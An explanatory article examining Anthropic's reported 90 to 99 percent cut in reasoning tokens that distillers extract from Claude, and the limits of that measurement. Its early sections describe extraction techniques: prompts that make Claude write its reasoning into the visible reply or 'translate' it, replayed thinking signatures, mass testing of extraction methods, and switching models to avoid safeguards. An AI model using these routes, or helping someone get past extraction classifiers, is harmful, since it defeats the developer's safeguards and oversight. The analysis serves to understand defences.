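# How Anthropic measured the 90 to 99 percent drop in data harvested from Claude by distillers

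## What is a distillation attack on Claude, and what do distillers take?

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new defences had cut the data that distillers harvest from its Claude models by around 90 to 99 percent. The company said the drop was in "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", as quoted by Reuters in *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

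In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of one AI model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to produce similar outputs. Suppose someone gives the teacher a short piece of code that computes an average and occasionally crashes. The teacher replies with a corrected version that has an extra line to handle an empty list. The developer saves the question and the corrected code as a pair. During training, a program gives the student the question and adjusts the student's internal numbers to make the corrected code a more likely reply. One pair has almost no effect, but a few hundred thousand pairs covering many kinds of bug can transfer much of the teacher's skill to the student.

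Distillation is not improper in itself. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for their customers, as Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, its first public account of the problem. Anthropic uses the term "distillation attack" only for covert, very large campaigns to copy a model's capabilities without its developer's permission, and a distiller is whoever runs one. In the campaigns Anthropic has described, the distillers sent Claude requests and kept the replies, much as a paying customer could. They did not copy Claude's own files. Anthropic objects to the false identities behind the requests, the breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions, and what the distillers then did with the replies.

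### Why distillers want the reasoning

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Claude, like other recent models, can write out its working before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, and the tokens in it are called reasoning tokens. Users normally see a shortened version, called summarised reasoning, instead of the full trace.

In the example of the faulty code, the answer alone gives the student the broken code and the fixed code. The full trace would also show the teacher running through the code with an ordinary list and finding nothing wrong, trying an empty list, seeing that the code divides by zero, and weighing two ways of handling that before choosing one. Training on this text gives the student practice at looking for bugs as well as an example of fixed code. It also provides far more material per question, because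 the student can learn to predict every token of the trace. A summary such as "the code fails on empty lists, so I added a check" gives the finding but leaves out the steps that led to it.

Anthropic believes distillers want the trace more than the final answer, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by the journalist 许 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In the company's tests, a student model trained on full traces did better at coding than one trained on summaries.

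Since Claude's users see only the summary, a distiller has to get at the trace indirectly. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's threat report of 10 September, described several methods. The crudest is to ask Claude for its reasoning. Operators whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba used a fixed prompt in each request to tell Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags in the visible reply. Another distiller told Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages.

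A more technical method exploited the "thinking signature", a reference that Claude's response contains in place of the raw trace. Anthropic's system uses the signature to look up the trace when the user continues the conversation. Anthropic says two Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn the signatures back into full text. Another lab tested more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different extraction technique. Most failed, and the lab built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

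Distillers also take other things. In February Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide, producing scores that could steer the training of another model. DeepSeek had also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step, which produces a plausible reconstruction that may differ from the original trace. According to the September report, other labs had Claude write practice tasks, filter training data and rebuild software developers' working environments from old transcripts. A distiller could keep doing most of this while the number of extracted reasoning tokens fell.

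### How distillers reach Claude

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The labs it accuses of distillation therefore go through resellers, which Anthropic calls proxy services or "transfer stations". These resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or use other people's API keys (the credentials software uses to send requests to Claude). They spread the traffic across Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms that also offer Claude, and when Anthropic bans one account, they switch to another.

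Anthropic wrote in February that one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers to make detection harder. Several labs may also share a network. Some of the accounts that Anthropic tied to Alibaba turned out to carry requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi. A fraudulent account is therefore not the same as a distiller, and a request from a reseller's account may come from a programmer who only wants help with code.

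In its September report, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies as though Kimi had written them. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and it kept at least part of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar to selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi later replayed its users' stored sessions through Claude to generate training data but, as far as Anthropic could tell, did not pass Claude's replies on to those users.

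Some labs get Claude's outputs without sending the requests themselves. Resellers often save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell the transcripts, and Anthropic said that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had transcripts from outside vendors in its training material. Anthropic also said that MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic inferred that its purpose was to collect exchanges. Purchased transcripts begin as ordinary people's conversations, and labs use them for distillation only later, where Anthropic can't see it.

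### The campaigns Anthropic has described

In the February account, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata and similar signals to attribute over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three labs. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for over 150,000, less than one percent of the total. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thought DeepSeek's use on this scale would have a negligible effect on its next model and was probably the work of a small team there. He thought the Moonshot and MiniMax figures reflected much broader use.

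Later figures were larger. In a letter of 10 June, described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic attributed almost 25,000 accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The September report put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together.

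The September report named seven labs and gave counts for five of them. The counts cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months, so the raw totals are hard to compare. The last column below, calculated from Anthropic's figures, shows each total divided by the number of days it covers.

| Lab | Window in 2026 | Exchanges (over) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
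| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

By this estimate, DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's, even though its total was smaller. Its total for two weeks in July was about 80 times its February figure, so Lambert's judgement, which was reasonable for 150,000 exchanges, does not apply to the summer. Better detection by Anthropic may explain some of the rise.

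In its October post, Anthropic singled out Zhipu, which trades outside China as Z.ai, as an example. According to the September report, Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days in June to extract reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8. It then sent the traces back through Claude to clean them up for training its GLM models. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in those ten days and wrote that most of them were for cleaning traces Zhipu had already captured.

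The other activity concerned hacking skills. Before the release of GLM 5.3, Zhipu researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into practice challenges and harvested solutions from the top model of another American lab, which Anthropic did not name. They used an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, mainly to grade the results. They had first tried Fable, the most capable Claude model on general release, but gave up when its cyber safeguards degraded their attempts. Anthropic chose this case to illustrate the danger of distillation, although by its own account Zhipu copied mainly from the other lab's model.

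### What the labs and the Chinese government have replied

Anthropic made all these attributions, and the labs have said little in public to confirm or contest them. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. Moonshot had not publicly responded to the American allegations when IIPLA, an intellectual-property association, published *China Denies US Allegations That Moonshot AI Misappropriated Anthropic Technology*.

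The Chinese government has said more. On 27 July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. As evidence of independent work, the ministry cited the very short interval between American and Chinese releases and said that Chinese models already led the world in some abilities. It did not address the fraudulent accounts or the traffic that Anthropic had described in February.

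The ministry repeated its rejection on 9 September, a day after the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责，商务部：美方指控于事无凭，于法无据* (冯, 2026) also quoted a narrower objection from An Bo, an AI professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. An argued that, whether or not the companies had used the outputs of American models, the public evidence did not support the advisory's conclusion that distillation was the core of their work. An said the evidence showed firms getting more out of scarce chips through better design. Both ministry statements came before Anthropic's September report, so neither answers its specific charges. Caixin's story on the report, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), still included the ministry's rejection.

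### Exchanges and tokens

Anthropic's totals for these campaigns count exchanges, each roughly a request and Claude's reply. The October figure counts the reasoning tokens that distillers obtained, and there is no fixed rate for converting between the two. Suppose a distiller makes 1,000 exchanges in a month and gets a 5,000-token reasoning trace from each, for a total of 5 million tokens. The next month, it makes another 1,000 exchanges but gets traces of that length from only 50 and none from the rest. The number of exchanges is the same, but the total number of reasoning tokens has fallen 95 percent, to 250,000.

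The American advisory did count tokens. *三大美国情报机构围剿中国AI，外交部商务部接连回击* (刘, 2026), a commentary hostile to the advisory, reports that the three agencies cited billions of tokens across millions of interactions since late 2024, taken from several American companies' models. These figures are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Ten billion tokens over Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would average about 66 tokens each, or a few sentences, which is far too short for a campaign seeking long reasoning traces. The agencies may have meant their figures as a minimum, or counted only part of the traffic. Either way, the published campaign totals cannot show how many reasoning tokens were being extracted before the drop Anthropic measured.

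## What fell by 90 to 99 percent, and why is it a range?

Anthropic described the drop in three ways. The October post opens with the claim that new methods had cut "the amount of data harvested by distillers" by around 90 to 99 percent. In a sentence that Reuters quoted, the company said the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". In the web page's short description, the kind of text that search engines and link previews display, Anthropic wrote that it had "reduced the rate of distillation by more than 90%".

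The sentence about tokens is the most specific because it names a unit. "Data" could cover anything Claude sends back, including final answers, summaries, code and grades. "Rate of distillation" is even vaguer. It could mean tokens per day, the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of Claude's traffic that goes to distillers. Taken literally, it describes the student's training, which Anthropic can't observe because it happens on the distiller's own computers.

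The claims about data and about tokens are almost certainly one measurement expressed in two ways. A quantity that is 10 times lower is a tenth of what it was, a fall of 90 percent, and one that is 100 times lower has fallen 99 percent. Since the endpoints match exactly, "data" in the opening presumably means reasoning tokens. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, also translated the quoted sentence as a tenth to a hundredth of the earlier number.

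The match also suggests that Anthropic started from the round factors of ten and a hundred and converted them into percentages. People often use these numbers when they know a quantity only to its order of magnitude. If this inference is right, "99 percent" is less exact than it looks and doesn't rule out a drop of 98 percent.

The page description gives the drop as "More than 90%", which makes 90 a strict minimum and sets no upper end. It also leaves out the caution of the opening paragraph, where Anthropic wrote "Early evidence suggests" before giving the range. Anthropic modified the post on 17 October, five days after publishing it, but kept the more confident description and changed the opening claim only by replacing "percent" with a percent sign.

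### What a count of tokens leaves out

The number of extracted reasoning tokens depends on how often distillers try, how often they succeed, and how much they get each time:

tokens extracted = attempts × share that succeed × average tokens per success

A fall in the total could come from any of the three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that distillers make 1 million attempts in a month and half of them succeed. The next month they make 2 million attempts, but only 2.5 percent succeed. Successful extractions drop from 500,000 to 50,000. If the average length stays the same, extracted tokens fall 90 percent even though attempts doubled.

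Banning accounts, by contrast, reduces the number of attempts, though each remaining attempt may be as likely to succeed as before. The average length of the extracted text could also fall on its own. A defence that let out only the first 500 tokens of every 5,000-token trace would cut the total by 90 percent, even if every attempt got something. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic both blocks extraction requests and bans accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start. The number of attempts and the success rate probably both changed, but the token figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

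The token figure also can't be converted into a number of accounts. By Anthropic's counts, Moonshot relayed about six requests per fraudulent account per day, while the operators linked to Alibaba averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day in the spring. With that much variation, closing half of the fraudulent accounts might stop most of the extraction or very little of it.

The count of extracted reasoning tokens also leaves out Claude's final answers, which is a larger omission. In February, Anthropic said that MiniMax's campaign, by far the largest of the three it described, targeted coding, tool use and the coordination of several tools or agents. It mentioned attempts to get at Claude's reasoning when describing DeepSeek's campaign and a later phase of Moonshot's, but not MiniMax's. A distiller can learn a good deal about coding and tool use from Claude's visible actions and replies.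 If MiniMax ran the same campaign again and Anthropic failed to stop it, the count might hardly rise.

Even for reasoning alone, it is unclear what counts as "extracted". Anthropic might or might not include the imagined reasoning that DeepSeek had Claude write for finished responses. A trace that Claude has translated into another language can have many more or fewer tokens than the original. A distiller might also extract the same trace twice, which doubles the tokens without adding anything new to the training data. These questions matter little if Anthropic applied one rule to both periods and distillers kept the same methods. But if distillers responded to the defences by, for example, asking for imagined traces instead of real ones, a count that excluded imagined traces would show the switch as a steep fall.

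The number of tokens taken from Claude doesn't measure how well a student model performs after training on them. Nathan Lambert made a similar point about the earlier campaign totals in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, where he called quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact". He noted that researchers have seen many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. So a tenfold drop in data could reduce the benefit to rival models by more or less than tenfold.

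### The arithmetic of the reduction

The percentage comes from a simple formula:

reduction = 1 − (tokens extracted after ÷ tokens extracted before)

Suppose distillers extracted 1,000 billion reasoning tokens (an invented figure) in some period before the defences. If they extracted 100 billion in an equally long period afterwards, the reduction would be 90 percent. If they extracted 10 billion, it would be 99 percent. A 90 percent reduction therefore leaves ten times as many tokens leaking as a 99 percent reduction.

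| Reduction | Tokens still extracted, out of 1,000 billion | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 100 billion | 10 |
| 95 percent | 50 billion | 20 |
| 98 percent | 20 billion | 50 |
| 99 percent | 10 billion | 100 |

Percentages make differences near the top of the scale look small. Going from a 90 to a 95 percent drop halves the data still harvested, and so does going from 98 to 99. "10 to 100 times lower" is more informative because readers can see at once that the best case leaves a tenth as much harvested data as the worst.

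At 5,000 tokens per trace (also an invented figure), a 90 percent fall would leave 20 million traces (100 billion tokens), and a 99 percent fall would leave 2 million (10 billion tokens). Either could be a substantial training set, but only because the example started from such a large total. If distillers had been extracting 1 billion tokens before, a 99 percent fall would leave 10 million tokens, or 2,000 traces.

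Radar Digital and 杨 both report the drop only as a ratio, without token counts for either period, so their figures don't show how much data is still getting out. A larger percentage drop doesn't necessarily leave less data, since a 99 percent fall from 1,000 billion tokens and a 90 percent fall from 100 billion both leave 10 billion.

The formula also requires periods of equal length or daily averages. If extraction held steady, comparing the raw total for a 30-day month before the defences with that for a single week after them would show a fall of 77 percent. There is no sign that Anthropic made this mistake, and "rate" in the page description suggests an average over time. But distillation campaigns come in bursts, so the choice of periods can change the result a great deal even when they are equally long.

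### Possible reasons for the range

Anthropic's qualifiers, "early evidence" and "around", explain why the endpoints are approximate, but not why the range is so wide. A 90 percent drop leaves ten times as much harvested data as a 99 percent drop. Radar Digital says the calculation uses Anthropic's own estimates of the tokens extracted, but neither it nor 杨 explains the range. The explanations below are inferences from the wording and from Anthropic's statements about the campaigns.

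The range may express uncertainty about a single total. Resellers mix distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers, so some traffic is hard to classify. Suppose distillers harvested 1,000 billion tokens before the drop. Afterwards, Anthropic is sure that 10 billion went to distillers but can't classify another 90 billion. The true reduction is then somewhere between 90 and 99 percent, and anyone planning around it would have to allow for distillers still getting 100 billion tokens, ten times the confirmed amount.

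The doubt could equally lie in the baseline. Perhaps Anthropic now monitors extraction closely and knows that 10 billion tokens got out, but kept poorer records earlier and can only place the old total between 100 billion and 1,000 billion. This gives exactly the same range. The present leak would then be 10 billion tokens whichever end was right, and the uncertainty would concern only how bad things used to be. (Traffic that Anthropic never detected is missing from both totals and is a separate problem.)

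The range could also cover several reductions, each measured fairly well. Extraction might have fallen 90 percent on one Claude model and 99 percent on another, or by different amounts for different labs. The overall reduction would then depend on how much of the original extraction came from each model or lab. If 900 billion of the original 1,000 billion tokens came from the model with the 90 percent fall, and 100 billion from the one with the 99 percent fall, 91 billion tokens would still be extracted, an overall reduction of 90.9 percent. If the volumes were swapped, 19 billion would still be extracted, a reduction of 98.1 percent.

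If some models are less well defended than others, distillers could also switch to those. In February Anthropic reported that when it released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax wanted the newest capabilities, but a lab could switch just as quickly to find weaker defences. An average based on last month's mix of traffic could soon be out of date.

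Or the reduction may have changed over time. Anthropic introduced its measures at different times, according to Radar Digital, so extraction might have fallen by 90 percent at first and by 99 percent once all of them were working. That would be the most encouraging explanation, because 99 percent would be the current figure. It would be bad news if extraction had instead fallen by 99 percent when the defences were new, then partly recovered as distillers found ways around them. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic acknowledges it doesn't know how long the results will last and has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get past the full set of protections.

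The wording slightly favours the explanation that the range reflects uncertainty about one total. Anthropic wrote of "the number" of reasoning tokens, and could easily have said so if it had separate figures for each model. The round factors also look like a rough estimate. This evidence is thin, and more than one explanation may be true.

For most purposes, however, the choice between these explanations matters little, because a fall of at least about 90 percent fits every one of them, provided that Anthropic's estimates are sound. If the range reflects uncertainty, about 90 percent is the lower bound. If it covers several models or labs, the overall fall can't be smaller than the smallest individual fall. If extraction changed over the period, about 90 percent is the smallest fall in that period. The range doesn't show whether the total fell by as much as 99 percent.

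### How the press reported it

Several headlines included only the favourable end of the range. The headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, included "by Up to 99%". 杨's headline also gave 99 percent as the maximum, and Radar Digital's used "up to 100 times". 杨 and Radar Digital both gave the full range in their articles.

"Up to 99 percent" isn't false, but it would also describe a 40 percent drop because it gives no minimum. The headlines left out Anthropic's minimum of 90 percent, which is better supported because it fits every explanation of the range. The 99 percent figure may apply only to one model, one lab or one good week. In the invented example, someone who remembers "99 percent" will think 10 billion tokens are still leaking when the true figure could be 100 billion.

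Abdullahi's summary put the word "suspected" before "AI reasoning extraction", and Radar Digital similarly described reasoning extracted by agents "identified as responsible" for distillation attacks. Both phrasings show that someone had to decide which traffic belonged to distillers before anyone could count the tokens.

Some coverage also misstated which quantity fell. The Deccan Chronicle, an Indian newspaper, ran the Reuters story under a subheading that said the safeguards had "sharply reduced extraction attempts". The subheading then quoted Anthropic's sentence about extracted tokens as though it supported this claim. The body of the story accurately described a fall in harvested data. 杨 made a milder version of the same error, writing that the safeguards had greatly reduced extraction activity before giving the token figure.

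Blocked attempts still count as attempts, and good defences can easily lead to more of them. One lab made a great many attempts while testing its thousands of extraction techniques, but got few reasoning tokens from them. If other distillers search for gaps in the new defences in the same way, attempts could rise for months while the number Anthropic reported continues to fall.

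## How does Anthropic decide that traffic comes from distillers?

To count the tokens that distillers extract, Anthropic has to judge separately whether an account, or the network behind it, is used for a distillation campaign and whether a single request is an attempt to get at Claude's protected reasoning. The two judgements can differ. A reseller's ordinary customers may never ask for a reasoning trace, and a customer with no connection to any lab may ask Claude to reveal its reasoning out of curiosity.

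Anthropic has published a fair amount about how it links accounts to campaigns, but less about how it screens requests. The press accounts of the October post don't explain whether the 90 to 99 percent figure is based on account linking, request screening, or both.

### Linking accounts to a campaign

In February, Anthropic wrote that it had attributed each campaign to a lab "with high confidence". It relied on linked IP addresses (the network addresses requests come from), request metadata (information about a request other than its text, such as when it was sent or by what software) and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, it also relied on reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

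Most of these signals are weak evidence alone, since everyone in a university building, for example, may share an IP address. The evidence is stronger when unrelated signals coincide, as they did for DeepSeek. Its accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic took the timing as a sign of load balancing, in which an operator spreads work over many accounts to get more done without any one account standing out. Anthropic then used request metadata to identify specific researchers at the lab.

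Moonshot was harder to spot because it used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes. Anthropic linked the traffic to Moonshot by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it didn't publish which details matched. It checked the timing of the MiniMax traffic against that company's public product roadmap.

Some of the evidence in the September report seems to come from the distillers' own conversations with Claude. Anthropic reported that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and monitor training runs, and that Zhipu's employees turned to other models because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic could not learn an employee's reasons from IP addresses or payment cards. The most likely explanation is that the employees discussed their reasons with Claude, though this is an inference.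 If so, Anthropic has much stronger evidence against at least some labs than network traffic alone could provide.

Outsiders can't check much of this. For a dating-app scam described in the same report, Anthropic listed web domains and a network address that other companies could look up in their own records. It gave no such list for the distillation cases.

### Why one request looks harmless and thousands do not

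The February post included an approximate version of a prompt Anthropic had seen. In it, the user tells Claude that it is "an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights backed by "complete and transparent reasoning". Many honest customers write prompts like this, so a single copy can't identify a distiller. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

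Distillers keep their instructions nearly fixed and change the data because a training set needs many different problems with answers in a consistent form. A human analyst, by contrast, asks follow-up questions, changes the subject and stops working in the evening.

Repetition alone doesn't show that traffic comes from distillers, though. A company that sells a data-analysis tool built on Claude will also send the same instructions thousands of times a day, and so will an academic running a benchmark. But they would normally use one account, or a handful, in their own names. It is much harder to think of an innocent reason for spreading the same work over hundreds of accounts made to look unrelated.

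Of the summer 2026 campaigns, Alibaba's fit the February description better than Moonshot's. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which would stand out in almost any system. The accounts that Moonshot used to forward its customers' requests sent about six a day each, and most appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Because those requests came from real people, they were presumably as varied as ordinary traffic, and looking for volume or repetition would have found little. Anthropic probably relied on links between the accounts, or on Moonshot's later attempts to recover the reasoning from the saved exchanges.

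Anthropic tries to attribute a whole network to an organisation before it acts, instead of banning reseller accounts one by one. It can also ask the owner of a suspicious account to verify their identity, which gives wrongly suspected customers a way to keep their access. Attribution doesn't always succeed. *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's page about the team that does this work, lists detection, investigation and attribution as separate steps, and says attribution happens only "where the evidence allows". Anthropic may therefore see traffic that looks like distillation without knowing which lab is behind it.

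Naming the right lab matters less for the October figure than for sanctions. If Anthropic blames Alibaba for requests that DeepSeek sent through a shared network, the total number of extracted tokens stays the same. The total changes only if Anthropic mistakes an ordinary customer for a distiller, or the reverse.

### Screening single requests

The two-stage classifier automatically checks requests for attempts to extract protected reasoning. In February, Anthropic mentioned earlier classifiers that detect prompts designed to draw out reasoning for use as training data, and it strengthened its extraction classifiers around the launch of Fable 5 in June. The two-stage system now covers most of Anthropic's main commercial models, and Wallstreetcn reports that it has blocked several new kinds of attack.

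The press accounts don't describe the two stages. In a common design, a small, fast classifier checks every request and passes the doubtful ones to a larger, slower classifier, which makes the decision. Anthropic's system may work like this, but that is a guess based on the name.

The distillation filter wrongly flags less than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. Comparing this rate with an earlier figure from Anthropic doesn't show how much the filter improved. According to Boing Boing's *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*, the filters on Fable 5 at its launch redirected "less than 5%" of sessions to a weaker model and sometimes caught harmless requests. Those filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry as well as distillation, and the 5 percent included requests that Anthropic meant to catch.

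Anthropic also compared the system with the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. 杨 reports that Anthropic described the two as roughly equal in robustness, which presumably means how hard it is for a determined person to get past them. Wallstreetcn's sentence could also mean that their false-positive rates are similar, but it probably refers to robustness, because 杨 gives the false-positive rate separately. Anthropic treats biological weapons as one of the gravest risks from its models, so it is claiming a demanding standard, though the comparison includes no number.

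Anthropic wrote in its September report that its biological classifiers robustly guard the content they cover, but that no classifier can reliably tell what a user intends when the same research could produce either a medicine or a poison. Requests for reasoning traces raise a milder version of this problem, since a developer whose software agent keeps failing has a legitimate reason to want to see its full reasoning.

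Even a classifier that is very hard to fool can't stop anything in traffic that never passes through it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported a long period in which the biological classifiers were not running on contractors' exchanges. So even if Anthropic's comparison is fair, it supports a claim about how hard the classifier is to get past where it is switched on, but doesn't establish what share of all extraction the classifier catches.

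### What a low false-positive rate leaves open

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are extraction attempts. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90 percent of the extraction attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other requests.

| | Extraction attempts | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 999 |
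| Not flagged | 100 | 998,001 |

The classifier flags 1,899 requests, but only 900 of them, about 47 percent, are real extraction attempts. The false-positive rate is tiny, but it applies to almost a million legitimate requests, while the detection rate applies to 1,000 attempts. A false-positive rate below 0.1 percent therefore doesn't show that most flagged traffic is distillation, because that also depends on how common extraction attempts are.

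The classifier's flags are more reliable if Anthropic looks only at accounts it already suspects. Suppose all 1,000 attempts come from one reseller network, which sends 10,000 requests in total. The classifier still catches 900 attempts but wrongly flags only 9 of the 9,000 legitimate requests, so about 99 percent of its flags are correct. This is a good reason to combine the two judgements when counting, using the evidence about accounts to narrow the search and the classifier to pick out the extraction.

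If the two stages follow the common design, they would help explain how Anthropic got the rate so low. In the first example, an initial classifier could wrongly flag 2 percent of legitimate requests (19,980), and a more careful one could wrongly confirm 5 percent of those, which leaves 999. But a real attempt is caught only if both stages flag it. If the initial classifier flags 950 of the 1,000 attempts and the careful one confirms 900 of those, each stage misses 50. Tuning either stage to flag fewer legitimate requests would usually let more attempts through.

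The detection rate matters more than the false-positive rate for judging how much data still gets out, because a classifier that never flagged anything would have a false-positive rate of zero. Radar Digital, 杨 and Wallstreetcn all report the false-positive rate, but none gives a detection rate.

Anthropic's researchers published both rates for a different tool four days after the October post. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude judge the safety of each conversation immediately after replying. On Fable 5, this caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The tool looks for misuse in general, so these results can't replace the missing rate for distillation. They show that a detector useful enough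 to deploy can miss a fifth of its targets. They also show why detection rates are hard to measure. The 78 percent is relative to what another classifier found, so it leaves out harmful conversations that both systems missed.

### Which judgement supplies the count

Counting tokens "extracted by distillers", as Anthropic puts it, seems to require deciding which accounts belong to distillers and which replies revealed Claude's reasoning.

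That is an inference from a few words, and Anthropic could have produced the number in several ways. It could have added up the reasoning received by accounts it had attributed to distillers, or counted every successful extraction that a classifier recognised, regardless of who owned the account. It could also have closely checked a random sample of suspicious traffic and scaled up the result, which would fit Radar Digital's word "estimates".

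Anthropic keeps some kind of token count for distillers' traffic. Wallstreetcn reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. But that total presumably includes much besides reasoning, such as prompts and ordinary answers, and it covers traffic that Anthropic refused.

The choice of method could change the result considerably. Most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were for cleaning captured traces, yet Anthropic counted only 770,609 exchanges through the part of Zhipu's system that did this cleaning. The smaller count must use a narrower definition, which Anthropic didn't state. Neither number measures fresh extraction, because a trace has to be captured before anyone can clean it.

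### Extraction that Anthropic does not detect

Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, whatever method it uses. Suppose detected extraction falls from 100 units to 1, a drop of 99 percent, while another 5 units go undetected in each period. Total extraction then falls from 105 units to 6, or about 94 percent. If 20 units go undetected in each period, the total falls from 120 to 21, or 82.5 percent. The table also shows the effect on a measured drop of 90 percent. All the numbers are invented.

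| Undetected units in both periods | True fall if the measured fall is 99 percent | True fall if the measured fall is 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 percent | 90 percent |
| 5 | 94.3 percent | 85.7 percent |
| 20 | 82.5 percent | 75 percent |
| 100 | 49.5 percent | 45 percent |

In the last row, Anthropic was detecting only half of all extraction to begin with. Only a failure on that scale would turn a measured 99 percent drop into a true drop of about half. Smaller gaps in detection still matter for the amount that gets out, especially at the 99 percent end of Anthropic's range. With 5 undetected units, the real leak after a measured 99 percent drop is 6 units, six times what Anthropic would see. After a measured 90 percent drop, it is 15 units, one and a half times the visible amount.

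But undetected extraction is unlikely to stay constant, because distillers drop the methods that stop working and send more traffic through those that still work. If undetected extraction grew from 5 units to 20 while detected extraction fell from 100 to 1, total extraction would have fallen by 80 percent.

Some defences should also reduce the extraction that Anthropic doesn't detect. Preserved thinking, Anthropic's set of checks on reasoning that users send back to Claude, applies to new API accounts in general, so it can hinder a distiller whom Anthropic has never noticed. If detected and undetected extraction both fell by 99 percent, the measured drop would equal the true one.

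Better detection could even make the reported drop too small. Suppose distillers extracted 200 units in the spring and Anthropic detected half of them. By autumn they extracted only 10, and Anthropic detected them all with improved tools. Anthropic would measure a fall from 100 to 10, or 90 percent, although the true fall was 95 percent. This is a realistic possibility because the company strengthened its classifiers during 2026. Without a detection rate for each period, it isn't clear whether the reported drop is too large or too small.

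### When the same detector both blocks and counts

Anthropic might use the same classifier to block extraction and to measure how much remains. If a distiller found a wording that the classifier doesn't recognise, Claude would write out its reasoning and the extracted tokens wouldn't be counted. If every distiller switched to that wording, Anthropic would measure a fall of 100 percent while the distillers collected as much as before.

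The range suggests that Anthropic used a less circular method. If a classifier blocked everything it flagged, the same classifier would find nothing that got through, and the measured drop would be 100 percent. Anthropic reported that 1 to 10 percent remained, so it must have found that remainder in some other way, or in places where the classifier wasn't blocking, such as older models. This doesn't show that Anthropic found everything that got past the classifier, but it counts against the crudest version of the objection.

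A stronger answer would be to identify distillers independently, using payment methods, IP addresses and reports from other companies, which don't depend on how a distiller words a request. Anthropic could then examine what Claude sent to all the accounts that this evidence connects to distillers, including replies to requests that the classifier let through. This would give Anthropic a reasonable chance of finding an unfamiliar method of extraction.

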